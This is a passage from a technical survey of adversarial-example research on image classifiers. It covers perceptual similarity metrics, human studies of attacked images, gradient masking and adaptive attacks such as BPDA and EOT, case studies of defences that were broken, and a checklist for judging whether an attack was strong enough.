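Jordan and colleagues also attacked a network trained against both kinds of change. With noise of up to 8/255, the network still classified 36% of images correctly. When the attacker could also move pixels by up to 0.4 of a pixel, this fell to 23%, and the altered images were closer to the originals by both LPIPS and SSIM. But the study didn't test human viewers, so people may not find these images harder to spot.

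Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS against viewers' judgements in their study of image pairs. For each attack at each limit, they compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 when they computed LPIPS with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Even when computed with an untrained network, LPIPS matched viewers' judgements better than L2 distance did.

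The 0.94 is a correlation between averages. It supports using LPIPS to judge whether one attack is generally more visible than another, but averaging over many images hides the score's error on individual images. Fazlija and colleagues found no reliable metric for the attacks they studied, and they offer their more than 30,000 ratings for building a better one.

LPIPS has proved useful for training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples within an LPIPS limit, then tested it against the five attacks in the table at their medium limits. It resisted all five on 32.5% of images, although its training had included none of them. The figure was 12.3% for a network trained on L2 noise and 0.5% for one trained on L∞ noise. The LPIPS-trained network was less accurate on clean images, at 72.6%, compared with 75.3% for the L2 network and 81.7% for the L∞ network.

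### Fooling the metric

LPIPS and its successors are neural networks, so they have adversarial examples too. A small change to an image can raise the score sharply, and an image that differs visibly from the original can still get a low score. Attackers who minimise LPIPS are searching for such images, even if they don't intend to.

Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks with an LPIPS limit, the first similar to projected gradient descent and the second to the Carlini-Wagner attack. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes from the first attack and 27% from the second. The researchers also tested each attack on a network trained to resist it. The first succeeded on 68.6% of images and the second on 98.4%.

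The difference may arise partly because the first attack stopped short of the limit more often. The second may also have produced changes that are more visible than their LPIPS distances suggest. Either way, the same LPIPS limit of 0.5 can allow different levels of visibility, even in a study where the overall correlation was 0.94.

Several groups have tried to build metrics that are harder to fool, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes three approaches. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. During training, the metric must pick which of two distorted images is closer to a reference, while an attacker alters the images to provoke a wrong choice. LipSim starts from DreamSim, a newer metric that joins the outputs of three networks and tunes them on human judgements (*Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, 2024). The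 third approach measures similarity with CLIP networks that adversarial training has already made more robust for classification. The 2025 paper claims the best robustness yet for metrics of this kind, but also notes that making a network robust usually reduces its ordinary performance somewhat.

LipSim comes with a guarantee. It trains a network F to imitate DreamSim and builds it so that moving the input by some L2 distance can't move the output any further than that. If the metric is simply the distance between two outputs, changing one of the images by δ can then alter the score by at most the length of δ:

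$$\big|\,\|F(x)-F(x'+\delta)\|-\|F(x)-F(x')\|\,\big|\le\|\delta\|_2$$

If two images have a score of 0.8, any change of L2 distance 0.1 will leave the score between 0.7 and 0.9. This guarantee rules out sudden jumps, but it uses the L2 distance that the metric was supposed to replace. It also covers only the score's stability, and a stable metric can still disagree with people about which of two images looks more altered.

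### When the right answer changes

A budget is supposed to be small enough that every image within it keeps its true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples: small changes that make people read a different digit without changing the network's answer. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

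Their program takes a digit, such as an 8, and finds the most similar training image with a different label, allowing small rotations and shifts to line the two up. If that image is a 3, the program changes the 8 to look as much like it as the budget allows. In the L0 version, it also groups the differing pixels into clusters and tries copying only some of the clusters, to avoid changing more than necessary. One member of the team edited 50 more digits by hand.

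Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as a success if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. The L0 version succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing 25.9 pixels on average when it succeeded. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, the program succeeded on 21% and the hand editor on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

A defence can be proven robust and still mislabel these images. One defence came with a proof that at least 87% of test digits would keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the defended network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it covers the label from before the change, and that label was no longer correct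 for many of the images.

The defences also did worse than no defence. When a change within 0.3 had altered people's answer, an undefended network gave the new answer 33% of the time, and Mądry and colleagues' digit network never did. These percentages are rough because there were at most a few dozen such images. But Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in a series of networks trained to withstand progressively larger changes. The larger the change, the less often the network's answer matched people's on digits that had really changed.

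A network can ignore such changes and still score 99% on ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues say this is because the dataset is tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels is a poor definition of an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST, and noise of up to 0.4 doesn't disturb it. A network can rely on clues like this because the test set doesn't contain the images on which they would fail.

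Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance perfectly aligned with people's labels is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned in this sense if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the closest.

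But that definition is stricter than either test needs. It requires a photograph of a cat to be closer to every other cat photograph than to a copy of itself with the cat replaced by a dog. A measure of visible change only has to work for versions of the same image, so the proof doesn't rule out a good one.

### Human labels for attacked photographs

Digits are easy to change visibly because their usual budget is so large. For current benchmarks, it matters more whether the same thing happens to photographs at 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined this with the CIFAR-10 network that leads RobustBench at 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack fooled this network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 altered images and then the clean versions,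 marking each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4 also labelled the altered images.

The three people gave the altered images their original labels about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would correctly label every image on which the attack failed, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues treated an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for instance because the attack had drawn something like a deer over a horse. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

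The study is small, and all three labellers worked on the project. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so the attack can't be responsible for every mistake. Some CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to label at 32 by 32 pixels even without an attack. On the other hand, nobody checked the 7,371 images on which the attack had failed, and AutoAttack was designed to fool the network. A search for changes that affect how people label images might have changed the apparent label of more of them.

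*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports that, on CIFAR-100, attacks within 8/255 on one defended model "not infrequently" changed what the picture seemed to show. This observation is informal and has no count, so it adds little to the CIFAR-10 estimate.

Attacks on robust networks seem especially likely to produce such images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial examples made against a robust network fooled people more easily than those made against an ordinary one. A plausible reason is that meaningless noise doesn't fool a robust network, so the attacker has to add features that also mean something to people.

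### Why 100% can be the wrong target

Suppose that for a share q of the test images, some change within the budget ε makes people see a different class. Now imagine a classifier that always agrees with people. The attacker can use those changes to make it give a new label, and the benchmark counts each one as an error because it still expects the original. The ideal classifier's robust accuracy is therefore limited:

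$$R(\varepsilon)\le 1-q(\varepsilon)$$

A network that scores above this limit must be labelling some pictures of deer as horses. Training it to score higher would make it worse at the task people care about.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 39% of the invalid images misled most of the people, which suggests that q is at least 2.8%, or somewhat less if some of the original photographs were already misleading. The other invalid images, about 4.4% of the test set, show nothing recognisable, so they have no right answer. A network that still gives them the original label is either using traces that people can't see or guessing well, and neither is obviously good or bad.

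Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from their training runs that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% however much computing power and data someone used. This is close to the human figure, and they treat each figure as support for the other. But the agreement may be partly luck, because they extrapolated the 90% far beyond any network they trained, and the human figure comes from three people.

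Invalid images explain only some of the errors that current networks make. When Bartoldson and colleagues dropped the 727 invalid images, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. The network still failed on 1,902 altered images that met their test for validity, about 19% of the full test set. A ceiling of 90% or 97% matters little when comparing networks that score 65% and 74%, but it will matter once networks get close to it or if someone claims to have passed it.

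### When a distance can replace a viewer

Distance is most reliable as a measure of visibility when the kind of change stays the same. In Laidlaw and colleagues' table, the share of people who noticed a change rose with the limit in every row. If two defences face the same L∞ attack on the same photographs, and one raises the distance the attacker needs from 2/255 to 8/255, it is reasonable to expect more visible changes. That expectation isn't safe if one attacker adds noise and the other recolours the image.

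A small enough L∞ limit can also support a claim that people won't notice a change, because it stops the attacker from concentrating the change in one place. L2 limits support this claim less well. RobustBench's L2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change all three colour values of a single pixel by 0.29, or 74 steps out of 255, which could leave a visible speck.

The distance at which changes become visible depends on the images and the viewing conditions. At 4/255, people called 11% of Laidlaw and colleagues' altered pairs different, against 4.1% of identical pairs. If people who saw no change raised false alarms at the same 4.1% rate, they noticed about 7% of the changes. At 8/255, the corresponding figure is 36%. Those viewers had one second per image. Participants in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* first saw an unaltered image and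 a heavily altered one, which probably made changes easier to spot. Before calling changes within a budget invisible, an evaluator therefore has to test them on viewers at least once, with the intended kind of attack and images.

Shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large distance, so we can't conclude anything about appearance from a large distance alone. If an attack needs an L2 distance of 16 to beat a defence, someone still has to look at the images to judge whether the change is visible.

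## How weak attacks make a defence look strong

An evaluator can judge a defence by looking at the altered images or by measuring their distance from the originals, but both tests depend on the attack that produces the images. A weak attack may find no adversarial image, or may stop at one further from the original than necessary. The distance measured to that image is too large, and a viewer is more likely to notice the alteration. One weak attack can therefore make a defence look strong on both tests, so a good result on one doesn't confirm a good result on the other.

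### Rounding one number

Suppose the input is a single brightness value, 0.2, and the network misclassifies it if it is raised to 0.5 or above. The minimum adversarial distance is 0.3. Someone adds a defence that first rounds the input to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Everything from 0.375 up now becomes 0.5 or more, so the attacker only has to reach 0.375. The distance has fallen to 0.175, which makes the network easier to fool.

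A gradient attack that starts at 0.2 won't reveal this. Every value between 0.125 and 0.375 rounds to 0.25, so a small change to the input doesn't change the output. The gradient is therefore zero, the attack never moves, and the evaluator reports that the attack found nothing.

An evaluator who tries a cruder attack, such as a jump of 0.4 from 0.2 to 0.6, will still fool the defended network. The evaluator will then measure a distance of 0.4, a third more than the 0.3 without the defence, although the true distance has dropped by 42%. A viewer will also see a much larger change than the attacker needed to make.

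Rounding removes only the gradient that leads attacks to adversarial examples, and leaves many of the examples in place. This is called gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues warn that it can make attacks fail without shrinking the set of changes that would fool the model.

### How an attack loses its way

The fast gradient sign method can fail even without gradient masking. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses the whole perturbation budget in one step. If the loss surface curves along the way, the step continues in a direction that is no longer useful. Carlini and Wagner point out that the method was meant to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not to be a high-quality attack.

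They measured this effect on the inner-layer detector designed by Metzen and colleagues. It caught 99% of the adversarial examples from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

Repeating the gradient step many times solves the problem of the single jump, but only if the gradients are usable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can spoil them:

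- The gradient can be missing or wrong, because the defence uses an operation such as rounding or because of numerical errors. They call this a shattered gradient.
- The defence can make random choices, so the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it.
- The defence can feed the output of one network calculation into the next many times. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, the attacker ends up with less than a million-billionth of it. If each step doubles it, the gradient explodes instead.

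A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, without any special component, for example by making them point the wrong way.

### Giving the rounding step a slope

Athalye and colleagues get around shattered gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A program computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the network to get the loss, and the backward pass works back through the same steps to find how each one affected the loss. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation of that step.

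Many defences clean the image with some function g before handing it to an ordinary classifier f, and the cleaned image is close to the one that went in. The simplest smooth replacement for g is then a function that returns its input unchanged, which has a slope of 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the brightness example, the attacker rounds 0.2 to 0.25 and computes the network's gradient at 0.25. Suppose the loss there rises with brightness. The attacker moves the unrounded input up by 0.02, to 0.22, and repeats. The rounded value stays at 0.25 for eight steps, but at the ninth the input reaches 0.38, which rounds to 0.5, and the network misclassifies it. The measured distance is 0.18, just above the true distance of 0.175.

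Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps. Keeping the real component in the forward pass also matters. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement in both passes was much less effective against one defence and useless against another. This supports the suspicion about the 0.945 that He and colleagues measured for colour-depth reduction on CIFAR-10, because they had searched on a network without the rounding.

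When a long loop makes gradients vanish or explode, Athalye and colleagues search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker can then compute the gradient without going through the loop.

### Averaging over randomness

Suppose the true slope at some pixel is +1, but the defence's randomness adds +5 or −5 with equal probability. A single gradient is then +6 or −4, so an attack that follows its sign goes the wrong way half the time. If the attacker averages 100 gradients, the sign is wrong less than 2% of the time.

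This method is called Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. If t is the random transformation that the defence applies, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The cost is n gradient calculations per step instead of one, so evaluators are tempted to keep n small.

Carlini and Wagner had already used the same idea against the dropout detector, but only after their first adaptive attack failed. The detector caught the unadapted Carlini-Wagner attack 75% of the time on digits and 95% of the time on CIFAR-10. For their first adaptive attack, they merged the detector and the classifier into one function and attacked that, as they had done with other detectors, but the detector still caught it 60% of the time.

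They traced the failure to the loss. The detector calculates uncertainty from probabilities instead of logits, so again no single value of c worked for the whole search. They dropped the uncertainty score from the loss and attacked many sampled versions of the network at once, averaging the usual misclassification loss over them. If almost every version gives the attacker's label, the outputs hardly vary and there is little uncertainty to detect. This was the attack that succeeded 98% of the time.

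A researcher who stopped after the first attempt could have honestly reported that the detector caught 60% of attacks by someone with full knowledge of it.

### Losses that lead nowhere

Defensive distillation is the best-known early defence that looked strong because of the loss attackers used. It trains a network with its logits divided by a large number, called the temperature, and stops dividing them after training. At a temperature of 100, if the logits of two labels differ by 10 after the division, they differ by 1,000 without it. The losing label then has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. An attack whose loss uses probabilities therefore gets a gradient of zero.

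Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 that distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attack succeeded every time, with or without distillation, because it uses the logits directly.

An attack with a usable gradient can still fail if its loss measures the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent when a better value doesn't mean a more successful attack. Even a search that always found the best value of such a loss might not fool the defence. The researchers found this problem in many evaluations and consider it more fundamental than the difficulty of following gradients.

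### Attacks that ignore the defence

Li and Li proposed blurring each image before classification, replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the unprotected digit network and then blurred the results, 80% of the adversarial examples stopped working. An attacker who ignored the blur when creating the examples had to make changes three times as large for them to work after blurring.

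But averaging over a small square is the kind of calculation a convolutional network already performs, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as an extra first layer and attacked the combined network. The mean distance didn't increase. Both the 80% and the threefold increase came from attacking the network without the blur.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, tested in the same study, relied on a real statistical difference between adversarial and ordinary digits, which was that adversarial digits put more weight on the last principal components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around MNIST digits, where pixels in ordinary images are almost always exactly zero and the attack had changed them slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged, and CIFAR-10 photographs don't show the difference at all.

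Carlini and Wagner used non-adaptive attacks only as a first test. They expected any serious detector to pass it easily, and a detector that failed, as Metzen's did, would also fail against better-informed attackers. Passing the test is little evidence of how well a defence will perform once attackers find out how it works. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues describe evaluation against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility".

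The minimum adversarial distance doesn't depend on what any attacker knows, so a defender can't justify a claim about it by assuming that most attackers are lazy and will download a standard attack. That assumption could still be reasonable for a particular product at a particular moment.

### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. The designers had all claimed robustness to white-box attacks but had not proved it. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Using BPDA, EOT and the remedy for long loops, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of six of those seven to between 0% and 9%, while staying within the distance limits the designers had chosen.

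The seventh defence, by Samangouei and colleagues, kept 55% accuracy on digits. It replaces each input with the nearest image that a generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues say the principle behind it gives 0% accuracy, but imperfections in the actual defence stopped the theoretically best attack from working. It is therefore unclear how much of the 55% a more persistent attacker could remove.

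The other two defences used adversarial training and did not obscure their gradients. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at an L∞ distance of 0.031, about 8/255, in line with their claim. The later leaderboard figure for their network is only slightly lower, at 44.04%. Na and colleagues' variant kept 15% accuracy at half that distance. Of the nine defences, only Mądry and colleagues' has a reported gain that has clearly lasted.

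By 2020 nearly everyone who published a defence tested it with some adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost nobody in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only existing techniques. They thought researchers too often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out what the new defence required. They offered their code or adversarial examples to all the designers. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group never replied.

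One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask gradients. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer produces 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, and k is 1. The next layer receives 3.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 3.1, the next layer receives 0, 3.1 and 0 instead, which may lead to a completely different prediction. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this jump, because the second output is set to zero there and contributes nothing to the gradient.

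In a large network, small changes to the image trigger many such switches. The loss changes abruptly, and its slope at any point is informative only very close to that point. The designers hoped this would stop gradient attacks from finding adversarial examples close to the original.

But the jumps don't prevent an attacker from measuring the broader trend. The attacker can add random noise u to the image in a series of trials, record how much the loss changes each time, and average:

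$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{L(x+\mu u_i)-L(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

Here μ sets the size of the trial steps. If the steps are large enough to cross many of the jumps, the average shows which way the loss rises overall. The method needs only loss values, so it works even for an attacker who can't see inside the network. Tramèr and colleagues recommend such methods for losses that are hard to differentiate, and list k-Winners-Take-All among the defences that need a different search method.

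They also warn about combining a new defence with adversarial training. If the new component weakens the attack that generates the training examples, the network trains on easy ones. Many of the combinations they examined were less robust than adversarial training alone.

### Sabre

Sabre, a defence accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, one of the main computer security conferences, filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its designers, Diallo and Patras, reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, down from 29%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke four successive versions of the code by changing a single line each time.

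In the first version, the designers tested the filter with BPDA, which made the attack treat the filter as if it did nothing. But the filter already had a usable gradient, and BPDA replaced it with a worse one. When Carlini removed BPDA, accuracy on digits with a budget of 0.3 fell below 5%, and it fell to 0% when he also increased the number of attack steps from 7 to 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

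The designers then added a rounding step, which they said had been part of the defence all along. They had written their own rounding function so that it would have a gradient. Up to a scale factor, it returned the rounded value minus a small multiple of the input. Subtracting this multiple hardly changes the result, but it makes the function's slope negative almost everywhere. Standard L∞ attacks use only the gradient's sign, which was now reversed. Carlini calls it the most extreme gradient masking he has seen.

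This time Carlini added BPDA, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though on a network he had trained himself. It succeeded on only 21% of digits. For digits, the defence rounded every pixel to black or white, so an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could flip a pixel only if its brightness was between 0.2 and 0.8. Most pixels in a digit are already nearly black or nearly white. The protection is real, but it comes from the rounding. Xu, Evans and Qi had reported in 2017 that attacks succeeded on only 13% of digits with rounding alone. When Carlini made the defence round to tenths instead, the attack succeeded every time.

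The third version rounded to eight levels without trying to give the rounding a usable gradient, and appeared to keep 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini removed the rounding from both the forward and backward passes while he searched for adversarial examples, then put it back to test them. In this case, that was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%.

The fourth version had no rounding. The designers' own attack now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the attack's direction by negating the step size. Accuracy fell to 4%, which is worse than guessing. He didn't establish why the gradients pointed backwards.

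In a reply that Carlini prints in full, Sabre's designers said they had understood an adaptive attack to mean picking the most suitable of several existing attacks for each image. They said that designing a new attack for Sabre was outside the scope of their paper, and that they had used BPDA only to make sure that the filter had a gradient. Carlini had objected that their 92.66% accuracy at an L∞ distance of 0.5 was impossible, since that distance is enough to turn any image grey. The designers accepted the theory but answered that it doesn't guarantee that any attack would find such a change.

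That answer is correct about attacks, but accepting it means dropping the claim about the defence. If the adversarial examples exist and the attack missed them, the 92.66% describes the attack rather than the defence. Carlini replies that people will study any defence once it is published, and that hundreds of papers already offer robustness to a fixed list of attacks.

The printed reply predates the later exchanges, so this account of them gives only his side. According to him, the designers first called the rounding necessary and later said that the version without it matched their original experiments. He also says they wouldn't check his final set of adversarial examples.

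### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, looked more credible. It makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds noise to each, and collects predictions from many layers of one network. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling the scores so that no single layer or label can dominate, then taking a high score for each label, but not the highest. The released code takes the third highest.

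The defence's accuracy under AutoAttack was high but believable. Changes aimed at a particular label also looked like that label to people, as researchers had previously seen in robust networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this resemblance as a side effect of robustness.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. Each row from the fourth onwards adds to the attack in the row above.

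| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a simpler copy of the defence that used a plain average in place of CrossMax. The copy's loss was much easier to follow, and many of the resulting images also fooled the real defence. Taking the better of this attack and a second one for each image left accuracy at 10.9% and 13.6%.

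Zhang and colleagues had first reported accuracy near zero, which Fort traced to a bug in their attack. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each of which could change the image by up to 8/255. This limit was measured from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug and corrected it. Their corrected attack saves the adversarial images to disk, and a separate program then checks them against the original images and the defence.

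In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort also argues that Zhang and colleagues attacked a small demonstration version of the defence. With a larger model using all 54 layers, he measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack, a result he calls preliminary. In an informal test, he showed a lecture audience two of the attack images that the model had misclassified and gave them a few labels to choose from. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the model, "road" for an altered image of a house and "mountain" for one of the sea.

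Zhang and colleagues' own examples include some changes that people can interpret and some that they can't. The researchers conclude that interpretable changes don't prove robustness, though they see uses for the method in visualising and generating images. The defence gave much less protection than its first tests suggested, but it still gave some, since undefended networks score about 0% at this budget.

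### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in many small steps. Purification defences such as DiffPure, from 2022, add noise to a suspicious image and use a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear with it. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

Diffusion purifiers add random noise that changes the gradient on every run, and their long chain of cleaning steps takes so much memory that early evaluators approximated the gradient. BPDA's simplest form, which computes the gradient as if the purifier did nothing, doesn't help much either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how different purifiers respond to clean images. The approximation works well for blurring and JPEG compression because they return nearly the same picture, but it gives a poor gradient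 for diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to a clean image.

According to *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), Lee and Kim found in 2023 that AutoAttack may not test these defences properly, and proposed projected gradient descent with EOT instead. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported beating earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin, partly by adding a loss at intermediate cleaning steps. *ADBM* (2024) still judged the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient. It uses many attack steps and many EOT samples, and computes the full gradient. To save memory, it discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed, which takes more time.

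The estimates of robust accuracy have come down, but they still differ. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that puts it at 45.83%. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a 100-step attack, with the gradient taken through the whole defence, on 64 images that were correctly classified beforehand. The attack took two days on two GPUs and left an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%, or nine images. The set-ups differ and 64 images is a small sample, so part of the gap may not be due to the strength of the attack.

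*TARO* (2026) gives the lowest figure, 0.0% for two diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10. Its attack, DiffBreak, makes smooth, gradual changes and uses LPIPS to keep the image similar to the original. The attack doesn't stay within a standard distance limit, so the 0.0% doesn't refute a claim about robustness at 8/255. The result would count under the perceptual similarity test if viewers confirmed that the images look untouched. *TARO* also proposes its own purifier and reports that it holds up substantially better against DiffBreak, though this result comes from the purifier's designers.

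Diffusion purification therefore seems to keep part of its gain at fixed budgets. It is hard to say how much it keeps, because each additional EOT sample requires another pass through the whole purifier.

### Dummy classes

A dummy-class defence, a more recent design similar to the eleven-label detector of 2017, gives a ten-class network twenty outputs, one real and one dummy for each class. Training pushes altered images of horses towards "dummy horse", which the defence reports as "horse". An ordinary attack tries to push the score for "horse" below some other score, and "dummy horse" is the easiest to raise. The attack then appears to have succeeded, but the defence still reports "horse".

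Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, corrected the goal. For a true class y among K classes, the attack has succeeded only if

$$\max(Z_y,\, Z_{y+K}) < \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} Z_i$$

Their loss pushes down both scores for the true class and concentrates on whichever is higher. The weight on the real class is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(Z_y - Z_{y+K})}}$$

and the dummy class gets the rest. Suppose "horse" scores 4, "dummy horse" 6 and "deer" 3. An ordinary attack has already met its goal, since "horse" no longer has the top score. With c = 2, which is close to the best value they found for one defence, the new attack puts 98% of its weight on lowering "dummy horse".

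At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the leading defence of this kind had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. The new attack reduced that to 32.01% in 100 steps and 29.52% in 1,000. A figure in the same paper shows 26.42% for the 1,000-step attack, so the exact value is uncertain. The accuracy of another version, built on a different form of adversarial training, fell less, from 50.18% to 39.83%.

A good deal of robustness remains, but all these networks also use adversarial training, which gives robustness on its own. Yu and colleagues didn't test the same networks without dummy classes. Mądry and colleagues' early network does better under attack, so the dummy classes may have reduced robustness while improving accuracy on clean images, which is 88.81% for the leading defence.

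### Misleading scores for attackers who send queries

Some recent defences openly mask gradients to counter black-box attackers, who can see only a model's scores. Such an attacker changes an image slightly, submits it, and keeps the change if the margin between the top label and the runner-up shrinks. An early version of the defence AAA reversed the margin within short intervals. With intervals of length 1, it changed a margin of 2.7 to 2.3 and a margin of 2.4 to 2.6. An attacker who reduced the true margin from 2.7 to 2.4 therefore saw the reported margin grow and discarded the change.

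A reviewer's comments led to the discovery that attackers could look for larger margins instead. The designers then mixed rising and falling stretches, so that neither strategy would work throughout. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, beat this with an attack that looks for smaller margins until it stalls, then for larger ones until it stalls again, and keeps alternating. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

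They offer a replacement whose reported margin jumps between two branches, so that attackers can't tell which direction to follow. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, adjust the scores so that the attacker's estimated gradient points away from the true one. Their method is deterministic, so averaging doesn't undo it. Both teams report good results against adaptive attacks, but they tested their own defences.

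None of these three methods changes the label that the model returns, so every adversarial example for the undefended model still works and the minimum adversarial distance is unchanged. The defences can still be useful if they force an attacker to send more queries than a service allows. But they do nothing against an attacker who can see inside the model, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes no difference to attacks that use only the labels. An evaluator who measured the minimum distance using only a score-based attack could still report a large increase.

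## How to check that an attack was strong enough

If an attack finds no adversarial example, either there isn't one or the attack was too weak to find it. How much the failure counts in the defence's favour depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if an example existed. Call that probability s, and suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an image has no adversarial example within the budget. After a failed attack, that chance becomes

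$$P(\text{none}\mid\text{attack failed})=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\,(1-s)}=\frac{1}{2-s}$$

If s is 0.95, the chance rises from 50% to 95%. If s is 0.04, it rises only to 51%, and the evaluator has learned almost nothing. Nobody knows s for a new defence, because that would require knowing which images have adversarial examples. Evaluators can instead look for signs that s is low, or plant adversarial examples and measure how often the attack finds them.

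### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues built the checklist in their guide from mistakes in real evaluations. Many items compare two attacks, one of which should be at least as strong as the other. If that attack does worse, it isn't working properly.

**An attack should succeed at least as often with a larger budget.** Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. If an attack fools a network on 40% of images at 4/255 but only 35% at 8/255, the run at 8/255 missed adversarial examples for at least 5% of the images.

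**Unlimited attacks must always succeed.** This check catches attacks whose gradient is zero everywhere. The previous check can miss them because their success rate is the same at every budget, so it never falls as the budget grows.

**Iterative attacks must beat single-step ones.** If many small steps do worse than one large step, the iterative attack probably has a bug or a bad step size. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single image. The loss should move in the attacker's favour most of the time, and if it doesn't, smaller steps may help.

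**White-box attacks must beat black-box ones.** An attacker who knows everything about the network can do whatever a less informed attacker can. If attacks that don't use gradients do better than attacks that do, this is strong evidence of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying several kinds:

- Score-based attacks estimate a direction from the network's output scores.
- Hard-label attacks, such as the Boundary Attack, use only the label the network returns.
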